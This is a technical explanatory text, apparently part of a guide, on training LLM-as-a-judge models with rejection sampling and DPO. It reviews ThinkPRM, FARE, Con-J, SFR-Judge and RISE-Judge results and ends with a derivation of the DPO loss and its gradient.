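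Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, used a filter of this stricter kind to train ThinkPRM, a family of judges that mark each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. They took maths solutions from PRM800K, a dataset with a human label for every step. An open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, then wrote four assessments of each solution. A program kept an assessment only if it had a readable verdict for every step, every verdict matched the human label, and the text was at most 4,096 tokens long. They stopped at 1,000 assessments, split about evenly between correct and incorrect solutions. The solutions averaged 9.5 steps, so a judge that guessed at random on each step would almost never have passed the filter. The even split matters because a judge that approved every step would pass the filter on every error-free solution.

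They then fine-tuned four models on these 1,000 assessments. The table shows the models' scores on olympiad problems from ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in maths solutions, where random answers score 39.1. Outputs count as unusable if they never reach a verdict, get stuck repeating themselves or don't follow the required format.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Unusable before | Unusable after |
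|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4% | 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9% | 15.1% |

Much of the smallest model's gain must have come from learning to finish and to state a verdict, since more than half of its outputs had been unusable. A thousand examples probably did not teach it to check olympiad mathematics. The 14B model gained 14.5 points while its unusable outputs fell by 11, so much of its improvement may have the same source. This doesn't explain QwQ's higher score, because its unusable outputs nearly doubled. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the increase in unusable outputs came from using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

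They also tested the filter itself on assessments of the whole of PRM800K. Requiring the verdict on every step to match its label left 65,000 assessments. Requiring only that the final step's verdict match whether the solution's answer was correct left 128,000. A 1.5B judge trained on the larger set was clearly worse at guiding a search for correct solutions. This is direct evidence that lucky verdicts do harm, at least in mathematics, and a reason not to loosen the filter just to keep more data. Training on the 65,000 instead of the original 1,000 improved results on maths problems but lowered accuracy somewhat outside mathematics.

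### What repetition adds

Suppose fine-tuning made the earlier judge, which reasons soundly 40% of the time, produce sound rationales at the same rate as they appear in its training examples. That rate would rise to 57% after one round, 73% after two and 84% after three, and the judge's accuracy would rise from 70% to 79%, 86% and 92%. Real judges improve far less, because learning to imitate a sound rationale for one comparison doesn't guarantee a sound rationale for the next.

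Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can only reinforce sound reasoning that the judge already produces some of the time. A judge that never reasoned soundly would still guess the right verdict in half its comparisons, and training on those judgments would not teach it to reason soundly. *RL-STaR* (2024) proves a similar result for a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning. If the initial model has learned enough of the correct steps to do better than a random one, it can begin to improve, and faulty reasoning then becomes rarer in the training data with each round.

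Repeated training may also make a judge overconfident. *EpiCaR* (2026), which is about reasoning models in general, describes STaR as prioritising accuracy, often while making calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right) much worse. This may happen because the filter keeps right verdicts regardless of the model's confidence and removes every example in which the model was confident but wrong. Overconfidence in a judge matters most when a developer uses the split of votes among many judgments to measure doubt.

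### Settings, and how FARE was trained

Xu and colleagues applied the algorithm to the 2.5 million samples they had collected for FARE. They generated four judgments per sample at a temperature of 0.9, up to 10 million in total, and kept one correct judgment per sample at random. FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. FARE-8B started from the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B because they found the chat version hard to train further. They first fine-tuned the base version on filtered judgments from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so FARE-8B relied on a teacher at the start, although they recommend the method for doing without one.

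At a temperature of zero, the judge writes the same judgment every time, so sampling four is no better than sampling one. STaR used this setting and acknowledges that it may limit which rationales the model explores. A high temperature makes the reasoning more varied, so the judge reaches the right verdict at least once on more of the hard comparisons, but it presumably also produces more careless reasoning that reaches the right verdict by luck. Khalifa and colleagues used 0.1, which suits a filter that checks every step and a teacher that is already fairly reliable.

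**Restarting or continuing.** STaR and *Self-Taught Evaluators* restart each round from the original model, while FARE continues from the previous round's weights. Restarting makes sense when every round uses the same comparisons, because a model that kept training on them would repeatedly see its own phrasing. FARE used new comparisons in every round, so restarting would have lost what the model learned in earlier rounds. Each round used 50,000 samples for the 8B model and 250,000 for the 20B, giving about 50 and 10 rounds respectively. Larger rounds save time but make the data less on-policy. With 128 examples per update, the last updates in a round of 250,000 could use judgments generated by the model as it was nearly 2,000 updates earlier.

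Xu and colleagues did not test other values of $K$, other temperatures or restarting, so only argument supports these choices. Their ablations cover the order of the examples and the use of verdict-only examples.

Within each round, FARE trains first on comparisons where all four judgments were right and last on those where only one was. Compared with random order, this raised the 8B model's score on ProcessBench, which tests finding faulty steps, from 53.4 to 58.0, but lowered its average over five pairwise benchmarks from 61.5 to 61.1. This order may help more with finding faulty steps because those judgments vary more in difficulty, but Xu and colleagues offer no explanation.

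**Hints.** When the model fails on a problem, STaR shows it the right answer and asks for a rationale that leads there. For a judge, the developer adds the label to the prompt, keeps the judgment if its verdict matches the label, and removes the hint before training. This produces training examples from hard comparisons with little extra computation, but it trains the judge to write, without a hint, judgments that it could write only with one. For example, a judge told that A wins the ocean comparison can reach that verdict without counting the animals. Liu and colleagues found that hinted judgments sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Removing the hinted judgments still lowered DeepSeek-GRM's average after this stage from 68.8 to 68.0, while removing the unhinted ones lowered it to 67.4. Hints seem worth using as a supplement, but less so on problems where the judge has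 to work something out.

**Verdict-only examples.** The verdict accounts for very little of the SFT loss. To give it more weight, Xu and colleagues deleted the rationale from a fixed share of the kept judgments and changed the instructions to ask for only the verdict. Each of these examples is a comparison and its label, both of which were available without sampling judgments. Sampling affects these examples only by excluding comparisons that the judge never got right.

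The table shows how the share of verdict-only examples affected the average over the pairwise benchmarks and the ProcessBench score.

| Verdict-only share | 8B, pairwise | 8B, ProcessBench | 20B, pairwise | 20B, ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 61.4 | 52.1 | 72.5 | 83.6 |
| 40% | 61.1 | 58.0 | 70.8 | 82.5 |
| 50% | 61.6 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| 60% | 62.3 | 54.7 | 72.6 | 84.4 |
| 70% | 62.7 | 56.5 | 71.6 | 84.7 |

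Xu and colleagues chose 40% for FARE-8B and 60% for FARE-20B. The scores vary with little trend, and 40% and 70% tie on the combined average for FARE-8B. They chose the shares using the same benchmarks on which they report FARE's results, which slightly inflates those results. The effect is small for the 20B judge, since all five versions beat gpt-oss-20B, which scored 66.6 and 73.9.

In a further ablation, Xu and colleagues also removed the separate passage in which gpt-oss-20B thinks before it replies. Verdict-only examples worked better without this passage, with a pairwise average of 69.8 instead of 67.8.

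### What FARE gained

The table compares each judge with the model it started from and with three models that had no such training. Scores on JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench, a similar test with more varied reasoning, measure consistent accuracy.

| Model | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-8B's starting model | 48.3 | 40.6 | 60.5 | 78.1 | 38.3 |
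| Qwen3-8B, chat version | 52.3 | 43.6 | 64.8 | 79.9 | 56.7 |
| FARE-8B | 55.7 | 51.1 | 63.8 | 79.2 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B (FARE-20B's starting model) | 59.4 | 50.5 | 71.7 | 89.9 | 73.9 |
| FARE-20B | 64.3 | 57.1 | 74.4 | 90.5 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70.3 | 58.3 | 77.8 | 92.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 79.6 | 87.0 | 93.8 | 84.6 |

Both judges outscored their starting models on every benchmark. FARE-20B judged 17 more of JudgeBench's 350 comparisons correctly than its starting model did. That gain alone could partly be due to chance, but FARE-20B also improved on the other benchmarks. FARE-8B gained 7.4 points on JudgeBench, but it beats the publicly available chat version of Qwen3-8B by only 3.4 points there and trails it slightly on PPE Correctness and RM-Bench.

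The largest gains were in finding faulty steps, where FARE-20B matched GPT-5. On JudgeBench, it trailed GPT-5 and was also 6 points behind gpt-oss-120B, a larger model that had not been fine-tuned as a judge. For pairwise tasks, a developer who can run the 120B model may gain more from its extra size than from fine-tuning a smaller model on 2.5 million samples.

The judges also became more consistent. When the answers swapped places, the 8B model kept the same verdict in 82.3% of comparisons, up from 72.6%, and the 20B model did so in 82.9%, up from 77.8%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data, because consistency rose steadily during training.

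After training, FARE-8B did better when asked for a verdict with no rationale, scoring 60.0 instead of 55.7 on JudgeBench and averaging 69.2 instead of 66.0 on the pairwise benchmarks. Its rationales apparently made its verdicts worse on balance, even though the filter had kept only training rationales that ended in the right verdict. Without rationales, FARE-20B lost only half a point on the pairwise average but 11 points on ProcessBench, so the larger model does seem to rely on written reasoning when it has to locate an error.

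### FARE at work

Benchmarks with fixed answers do not show whether a judge is useful, so Xu and colleagues also tested FARE on tasks judges are used for. In the reranking test, another model (Llama 3.1 8B in the table) writes ten answers to each problem, and FARE picks one without giving a rationale. The ceiling is the score of a perfect judge, which would pick a correct answer whenever at least one of the ten was correct.

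| Problems | Llama's usual answer | FARE-8B's pick | FARE-20B's pick | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 24.7 | 35.7 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| CHAMP (competition maths) | 29.3 | 34.1 | 44.1 | 60.0 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 31.7 | 34.8 | 41.8 | 56.8 |

On MATH, FARE-20B closed 91% of the gap between Llama's usual answer and the ceiling, but its training data included both MATH problems and answers by Llama 3.1 8B. It closed 48% of the gap on CHAMP and 40% on BigCodeBench. Neither benchmark was among its training sources, so these results are better guides to what a developer can expect on new problems.

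When both models had to explain their choices, FARE-20B scored 49.9 on MATH and gpt-oss-20B only 29.8, so the training clearly helped. FARE-20B's picks also beat the usual answer for all four generators and all six sets of problems that Xu and colleagues tried. FARE-8B's picks did not always do so, and when the stronger Qwen2.5-32B wrote the answers to CHAMP, they lowered the score from 75.2 to 70.0. A small judge can therefore lower scores when it is weaker than the model it checks.

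In the verifier test, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on questions from several fields, using FARE to supply the reward. FARE saw each answer beside the known solution and decided whether they matched. With FARE-20B, the trained model's average over six benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 45.2. This final score was 14.1% higher in relative terms, or between five and six points, than with the usual method, a program that compares the two strings of text. The relative gain over that method with FARE-8B was 8.8%. Matching an answer to a known solution is easier than judging two answers without one, so these gains are weak evidence of how well FARE would work as a reward for open-ended writing.

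Xu and colleagues finally trained FARE-20B with one more round of rejection sampling on 15,000 code comparisons. They evaluated it on judging the quality of software test cases, a task on which gpt-oss-120B reached only 32% consistent accuracy. The general training had already raised the score 11.7 points above that of gpt-oss-20B, the base model. The extra round added another 10.5 points with well under 1% as much data.

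## Building pairs of good and bad judgments for preference optimisation

Rejection sampling discards every judgment that reaches the wrong verdict, while DPO uses those judgments as the rejected halves of pairs. Both methods sample judgments and check them against the label in the same way, but DPO also requires the developer to decide which judgments to pair and what to do with comparisons that yield no pairs.

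### Eight judgments of one comparison

*Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a school maths question as its example. The user asks for the height of a rectangular prism with a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base area of 16 square decimetres. Answer 1 includes the formula and arrives at 6. Answer 2 contains the line "96 / 16 = 5". Answer 1 is labelled as the better one.

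Suppose a judge writes eight judgments of this comparison, five right (R) and three wrong (W):

| Judgment | What the rationale argues | Verdict | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Answer 2 gets the division wrong | 1 | 60 |
| R2 | 6 × 16 = 96, so answer 1 is correct | 1 | 90 |
| R3 | Answer 1 shows the formula | 1 | 110 |
| R4 | Answer 1 is more complete | 1 | 150 |
| R5 | Redoes the division and finds the slip in answer 2 | 1 | 210 |
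| W1 | Answer 2 is more concise | 2 | 70 |
| W2 | Both are correct, but answer 2 is easier to read | 2 | 120 |
| W3 | Redoes the division, gets 5 and rejects answer 1 | 2 | 380 |

Rejection sampling would keep some or all of the five right judgments. For DPO, each right judgment can be paired with each of the three wrong ones, which gives 15 pairs, from R1–W1 to R5–W3. If the developer uses each judgment only once, there are three pairs, and two right judgments are left over. Ye and colleagues describe both methods. Their algorithm pairs every right judgment with every wrong one, which could give 16 pairs from eight judgments, but they mention at most four pairs in the text.

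The choice affects which comparisons dominate training. If the judge reaches the right verdict with probability $p$ and the developer keeps every pair, the expected number of pairs from $K$ judgments is

$$K(K-1)\,p(1-p)$$

With eight judgments, that is 14 pairs when $p$ is 0.5 and about five when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1. Comparisons on which the judge's verdicts are most evenly split therefore get the most weight. Judgments are also repeated across pairs, and each wrong judgment of the prism comparison appears in five. Capping the number of pairs per comparison reduces both the extra weight and the repetition.

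Preference pairs also affect position bias differently from rejection sampling. Take the earlier judge that is right 90% of the time when the better answer comes first and 60% when it comes second. Rejection sampling left it with too many verdicts for the first answer. If the developer keeps every pair, $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 in the first case and 0.24 in the second, so the chosen verdict favours the second answer in 73% of the pairs. Training on these pairs reduces the bias at first but could overcorrect it, so it is safer to balance the chosen verdicts between the two positions.

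The label does not show whether the reasoning is good in either judgment in a pair. Pairing R2 with W3 contrasts correct arithmetic with incorrect arithmetic, but pairing R4 with W1 contrasts a preference for completeness with a preference for brevity, which would teach the judge the wrong lesson whenever the longer answer is worse.

This could be a serious weakness. The hypothetical judge in the previous section reasons soundly on 40% of comparisons and guesses on the rest. If it reasons soundly about the same comparisons every time, its eight judgments of each will all be right, so those comparisons will produce no pairs. Every pair will then come from a comparison where it guessed, and the chosen rationale will be no better than the rejected one. If its soundness instead varies between attempts at the same comparison, 57% of the chosen judgments will be sound and none of the rejected ones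 will be. DPO on self-written judgments needs a judge whose soundness varies in roughly this way.

### When all eight agree

A judge that is right 90% of the time on a comparison will give eight right verdicts out of eight in 43% of cases, and one that is right 95% of the time will do so in 66%. Dropping a comparison that the judge always gets right does little harm, since there is not much left to learn from it. But if all eight verdicts are wrong, the comparison may be especially useful for training, or its label may be wrong.

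If the sampled judgments for an input don't include both a good and a bad one, the developer can sample more, as in rejection sampling, or have another model write the missing judgment. A judgment made after swapping the order of the two answers can't complete the pair, even if the verdict changes, because the swap changes the input and DPO compares two outputs for the same input.

Ye and colleagues use hints to generate both judgments. They tell the judge that answer 1 is better than answer 2 and ask for a rationale and a matching verdict, then tell it the opposite and ask again. Because one hint is correct and the other is incorrect, this gives a good and a bad judgment for any comparison, even if the judge would almost always reach the same verdict without hints. If the judge doesn't follow the required format, they use a second prompt to request the rationale alone, and a program adds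 the verdict. Training uses the ordinary prompt, without the hint.

As in rejection sampling, hints risk training the judge on text it could write only when told the answer. But when both judgments in a pair are hinted, both argue for a conclusion the judge was given, so signs of hinting appear in both and do little to distinguish the chosen judgment from the rejected one. Pairing a hinted correct judgment with an unhinted wrong one would lose this protection.

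### Con-J: the judge's own judgments, with hints

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, introduced this method in October 2024 under the name Con-J, for "contrastive judgments". The figures here come from the conference version of 2025. They started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and proceeded as follows:

1. The model wrote eight judgments of each comparison at a temperature of 1, with a limit of 512 tokens.
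2. A program sorted them by the label and formed pairs. It counted a judgment with no readable verdict as wrong.
3. The model wrote two hinted judgments of each comparison, which made one more pair.
4. DPO trained the model on all the pairs, with the original model as the reference. Ye and colleagues added an SFT loss on the chosen judgments, at a weight of one millionth, to stop those judgments from becoming less likely.

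The comparisons came from commercial datasets, with about 120,000 on creative writing, 50,000 on maths and 50,000 on code. One person labelled each comparison and a second checked it. Ye and colleagues trained a separate judge for each field. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 50.

| Judge | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
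| SFT on right judgments only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO without hinted pairs | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| DPO without the SFT term | 72.2 | 81.3 | 70.3 |
| DPO on verdicts without rationales | 72.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Scalar reward model, same data | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct judgments gained 1 to 2 points, while the full method gained 8 to 22. This comparison may understate what SFT can do. Ye and colleagues give one learning rate for Con-J and another 18 times higher for the scalar model. If they trained the SFT version at Con-J's rate, which is normal for DPO but low for SFT, it may have learned too little.

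Removing the hints lowered scores by 11 points on creative writing and 8 on maths. The 2-point drop on code was not statistically significant. Removing the hints also removes every comparison with unanimous verdicts, so these drops reflect the missing comparisons as well as any benefit from the hinted text itself.

The judge that wrote no rationales did as well as Con-J, though each of its training pairs needed only a right number, marked as preferred, and a wrong one. Ye and colleagues suggest that the judge's own reasoning added little because many of the answers already contained step-by-step working. On these datasets, then, the reason for pairing whole judgments has to be something other than accuracy.

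A public version of the judge was also trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference, an open dataset of 80,000 comparisons. It scored 79.6 on RewardBench's hard chat category, up from 44.8 for the untrained model and ahead of GPT-4o at 74.3. Its score on ordinary chat stayed at 91.3.

Ye and colleagues tested whether rationales protect a judge from flaws in its training data. They took maths comparisons that paired a preferred, correct answer with an incorrect one, and had GPT-4o alter a chosen share of them. For format bias, it rewrote the correct answers in plain language and the wrong ones in formal mathematical language. For verbosity bias, it summarised each correct answer, and the researchers appended the summary to that answer. A judge trained on these pairs could succeed by preferring plain or long answers without checking any mathematics. The researchers tested the judges on the original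 test set and on an adversarial one with the bias reversed.

On the adversarial set, Con-J did significantly better than the version without rationales once the share of tampered training data passed about 20% for format and 33% for verbosity. It also did better than the scalar model. The ordinary test set shows more clearly what the judges learned when every correct answer in the training data was padded. The judge without rationales was right on 83.0% of comparisons where the better answer was longer and on 47.1% of the others, while Con-J scored 68.0% and 58.7%. Con-J had also learned to prefer longer answers, but much less strongly, so it was less accurate when the longer answer was better.

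Much of this resistance was probably there before training. The untrained model had already been right in 85.6% of the cases where Con-J beat the scalar model under format bias, compared with 49.8% of the cases where Con-J lost. A judge that falls back on its earlier preferences is useful when the labels are flawed, but less so when the developer wants the labels to override those preferences, a difficulty that Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

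As training increased from 2,000 to 64,000 maths pairs, GPT-4o rated the judge's rationales as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. Ye and colleagues suspect that the verdicts improved faster than the reasoning because the labels concern only the verdict. Graduate students who rated 100 examples saw the same pattern, though consistency fell only very slightly, from 2.91 to 2.87 out of 3, while correctness rose from 2.95 to 3.47 out of 5.

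In most of the inconsistent rationales, the judge did not say which answer was better. In one, about soldiers building a 2,000-metre line, it praised both answers, including the one with the wrong sum, and then chose the right one. When GPT-4o rated consistency as low, the verdict was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall. A developer could send a comparison to a person when the rationale shows no clear preference.

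The quality of the chosen rationales also seems to matter. In a pilot, GPT-4o rated the rationales in 9,050 maths pairs whose chosen verdict it agreed with. Ye and colleagues then trained one judge on 3,181 pairs with top marks, which reached 67.6% accuracy, and another on 3,181 of the rest, which reached 64.3%. The pairs with top marks may also have been easier, so the gap may not be due to the rationales alone.

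### SFR-Judge: a teacher's judgments in three kinds of pair

In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the SFR-Judge family at Salesforce. (A different team wrote *Self-Taught Evaluators*.) The judges have 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters and can compare two answers, rate one answer or give a yes-or-no verdict. The training data came from 22 datasets labelled by people or models. A teacher, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote 20 judgments for each input at a temperature of 0.7. The training set has 680,000 preference pairs of three kinds.

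**Critique pairs** make up 70%. Each contains two full judgments by the teacher, one that matches the label and one that doesn't.

**Verdict-only pairs** make up 15%. A program deletes the critiques from critique pairs and changes the instructions to ask for a bare verdict.

**Reconstruction pairs** make up the last 15%. The judge reads the instructions, the user's request and a correct judgment, and has to reconstruct the original answers. In the ocean comparison, it would read that A names two animals as requested and B names three, then have to write "Dolphin and shark" for A and the longer list for B. The chosen output is the original answers, and the rejected output is an attempt by a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues count any attempt as worse than the original because a critique may not preserve everything in the answers.

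The verdict-only pairs help because the verdict is only a tiny part of a long judgment, which is a problem for DPO as well as SFT. DPO can widen the probability gap between the chosen and rejected judgments by making some phrase in the chosen critique more likely, without making the judge more likely to pick the right answer. When the outputs are just "A" and "B", DPO can widen the gap only by shifting probability from one letter to the other.

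The researchers trained several 8B judges to see what each ingredient contributed. They scored the judges' ratings by their correlation with reference ratings, where 1 is perfect.

| 8B judge | Pairwise accuracy | Yes-or-no accuracy | Rating correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.3 | 82.4 | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2 | 82.8 | 0.66 |
| Without verdict-only pairs | 76.3 | 84.3 | 0.68 |
| Without reconstruction pairs | 80.3 | 84.8 | 0.70 |
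| All three kinds | 80.9 | 85.4 | 0.68 |

Leaving out the verdict-only pairs lowered the score on pairwise comparisons by 4.6 points, even though the judge still wrote critiques when tested. Reconstruction added about half a point on the first two tasks and slightly lowered the score on the third, so a developer with limited time could reasonably skip it.

When the finished 8B judge gave its verdict without a critique, it lost less than one point of pairwise accuracy, but its correlation on ratings fell from 0.68 to 0.58. Wang and colleagues liken this to how people find it harder to rate a single answer than to compare two.

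Across seven pairwise benchmarks, the 70B SFR-Judge averaged 84.3, the 12B 81.5 and the 8B 80.9, compared with 76.8 for GPT-4o and 75.5 for the public Con-J. The 70B judge also matched GPT-4o on ratings (0.76 against 0.75) and on yes-or-no verdicts (85.6 against 85.5). The 8B judge is probably weaker than its average suggests, because two of the seven benchmarks, PreferenceBench and EvalBiasBench, come from the makers of datasets that SFR-Judge was trained on. Without those two, the 8B judge averages 77.4 and GPT-4o 76.5.

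Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. In 89.0% of comparisons, the 8B judge kept its verdict when the answers were swapped, up from 71.9% before training. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the teacher's critiques supported its verdicts, but the results do not suggest that this did much harm. When GPT-4 checked the individual claims in each critique, the 8B judge's critiques scored 83.0 for accuracy, about the same as critiques by people, and the 70B judge's scored 93.1.

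### RISE-Judge: a teacher first, then the judge's own mistakes

The third recipe uses far less data. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, split their comparisons by difficulty and used a different training method for each part:

1. GPT-4o judged every comparison in both answer orders, under instructions that a program had varied in wording, criteria and language.
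2. If GPT-4o was right in both orders, its judgment went into the SFT set. All other comparisons went into the DPO set, without GPT-4o's judgments.
3. SFT trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on the first set, along with some general conversation.
4. The resulting judge wrote six judgments of each comparison in the second set, at a temperature of 0.9. A program used the labels to form pairs.
5. DPO trained the judge on these pairs, with the SFT version as the reference model and an SFT term weighted at 0.2.

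The first stage teaches the judge to work through both answers step by step and state a verdict. The second focuses on comparisons where that isn't enough. The 32B judge used 20,000 examples in each stage. A 7B version used 40,000 in the first and 33,000 in the second.

On RewardBench, the standard chat version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 87.0. SFT alone brought the base model to 87.7, and DPO alone brought the chat version to 91.8. The two stages together reached 92.7, the same score as SFR-Judge-70B, which used 17 times as much data. Most of the gain clearly came from DPO. The SFT stage added only 0.9 points, on one benchmark, and doubling the DPO data to 40,000 changed little. The 7B version scored 88.2.

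Yu and colleagues also used the 32B judge to choose answers for training an internal chat model with DPO. The model's score on AlignBench, a Chinese chat test, rose from 7.20 to 7.60 out of 10, compared with 7.40 when GPT-4o chose the answers.

Sending GPT-4o's failures to the DPO set concentrates wrong labels there, because a strong model will usually "fail" when the label is wrong. The paper doesn't discuss this problem. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and GPT-4o agrees with 80% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones in both orders. Out of 1,000 comparisons, 235 go to the DPO set, and 45 of those, or 19%, are mislabelled. In the SFT set, the share is under 1%. Some mislabelled comparisons will drop out because all six judgments contradict the label, but the rest train the judge to prefer its mistaken judgments. Developers who copy this recipe should have people check a sample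 of the DPO set before training on it.

### Choosing which judgments to pair

The judgments in a pair can come from the judge being trained or from a teacher model. Using the judge's own wrong judgments should help it directly, because training then lowers the probability of mistakes it actually makes. Lowering the probability of mistakes that only another model would make helps less. But a strong teacher may write better examples of correct judgments than the judge can.

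The evidence doesn't settle whether a larger model or the judge itself should write the judgments, because no experiment in the three papers trains the same judge on each kind of pair and compares the results. With the same prompts before and after training, SFR-Judge-8B gained 9.6 points from a larger model's judgments. SFR-Judge-70B gained 3.5 points from judgments written by the model it started from, but it also had less room to improve. Yu and colleagues used a teacher for SFT and then the judge itself for DPO, which seems a sensible default for a model that can't yet judge well. A model that already follows judging instructions can probably start with its own judgments.

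If chosen judgments are usually longer than rejected ones, DPO can teach the judge to write at length instead of judging well. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, long judgments reached the 512-token limit before giving a verdict. When the researchers did not count these as rejected, the judge's output grew steadily longer during training. Yu and colleagues balanced the lengths of the answers being compared, which guards against a preference for long answers but not against long judgments.

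A simple remedy is to pair each wrong judgment with the right one closest to it in length. For the prism comparison, this pairs R1 with W1 (60 and 70 tokens) and R3 with W2 (110 and 120). W3, at 380 tokens, has no close match, but dropping it would lose the only wrong judgment with an arithmetic error, perhaps the most useful of the three. It may be better to allow pairs with mismatched lengths and check that chosen and rejected judgments have similar average lengths across the dataset.

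To test how wrong the rejected judgments should be, Wang and colleagues trained two early 8B judges on correct judgments from the 70B teacher. The incorrect judgments came from the same teacher for one judge and from an 8B model for the other.

| Source of the wrong judgments | Pairwise accuracy | Same verdict after swapping answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B teacher | 78.8 | 85.9 |
| 8B model | 77.6 | 80.7 |

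They conclude that pairs are more useful when the two judgments are hard to tell apart. When different models write the two judgments, the judge can also tell them apart by style, without learning anything about the answers.

The two judgments in a pair can be too similar, however. If a judgment shows that 6 × 16 = 96, finds the mistake in answer 2 and then gives its verdict as 2, a program will mark it as rejected, and DPO will make the sound reasoning less likely along with the wrong verdict. The developer can catch these cases by having another model read each rationale with the verdict removed and identify which answer it favours. If that answer differs from the verdict, the judgment is a poor choice for either half of a critique pair.

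## The DPO loss, the reference model and other regularisation

Training on judgment pairs has to widen the gap in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected judgment without damaging the judge's other abilities. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) report in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a naive loss, which pushes equally hard on every pair, can make a language model degenerate. DPO therefore pushes less on pairs where the gap, measured against the reference model, has already widened. The reference model is one of several forms of regularisation, which keeps training from moving a model too far.

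### From a penalised reward to a loss

Let $c$ be a comparison with its instructions, $j$ a whole judgment, and $r(c,j)$ a reward for writing that judgment. The derivation starts from a goal that reinforcement learning already used, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{j\sim\pi(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(c,j)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)\Big]$$

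KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{j}\pi(j\mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi(j\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j\mid c)}$$

The KL divergence of the trained judge from the reference model is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference chooses A half the time and the trained judge chooses A 90% of the time, and neither writes a rationale, the divergence is $0.9\log 1.8+0.1\log 0.2$, or about 0.37. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

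This problem has an exact solution. Define a distribution that multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^{*}(j\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(j\mid c)\,e^{r(c,j)/\beta},\qquad Z(c)=\sum_{j}\pi_{\text{ref}}(j\mid c)\,e^{r(c,j)/\beta}$$

For any model $\pi$, the penalised reward on $c$ then equals $\beta\log Z(c)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative, so the best model is $\pi^{*}$.

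Suppose the reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference is right 70% of the time. The optimal judge is right 86% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, and more than 99.99% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, the right judgments keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference for either value of $\beta$. If 57% of the reference's right judgments rest on sound reasoning, as in the earlier example of a judge that often guesses, so do 57% of the optimal judge's.

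Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, because it sums over every judgment the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(c,j)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(j\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

Two judgments of the same comparison share the same $Z(c)$, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards. Putting the trained judge $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^{*}$ gives the DPO loss for a chosen judgment $j^{+}$ and a rejected judgment $j^{-}$:

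$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(j^{+}\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^{+}\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(j^{-}\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^{-}\mid c)}\right)$$

This is the loss of a scalar reward model, with the score replaced by $\beta$ times a log-ratio, which is called the implicit reward. The expression in the large brackets is the margin. The formula printed in the SFR-Judge paper omits the logarithms, so developers should use the original DPO formula.

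### What one update does

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the judge:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}}\,\Big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(j^{+}\mid c)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(j^{-}\mid c)\Big]$$

Here $m$ is the margin. In a training step, one term acting alone would raise the log-probability of the chosen judgment, and the other acting alone would lower that of the rejected one. The weight sets the strength of both effects. At the start, the judge and the reference are the same model, so every margin is 0, every weight is 0.5 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. When a pair's margin reaches 3, its weight falls to 0.05. If the margin moves the wrong way, to −3, the weight rises to 0.95.

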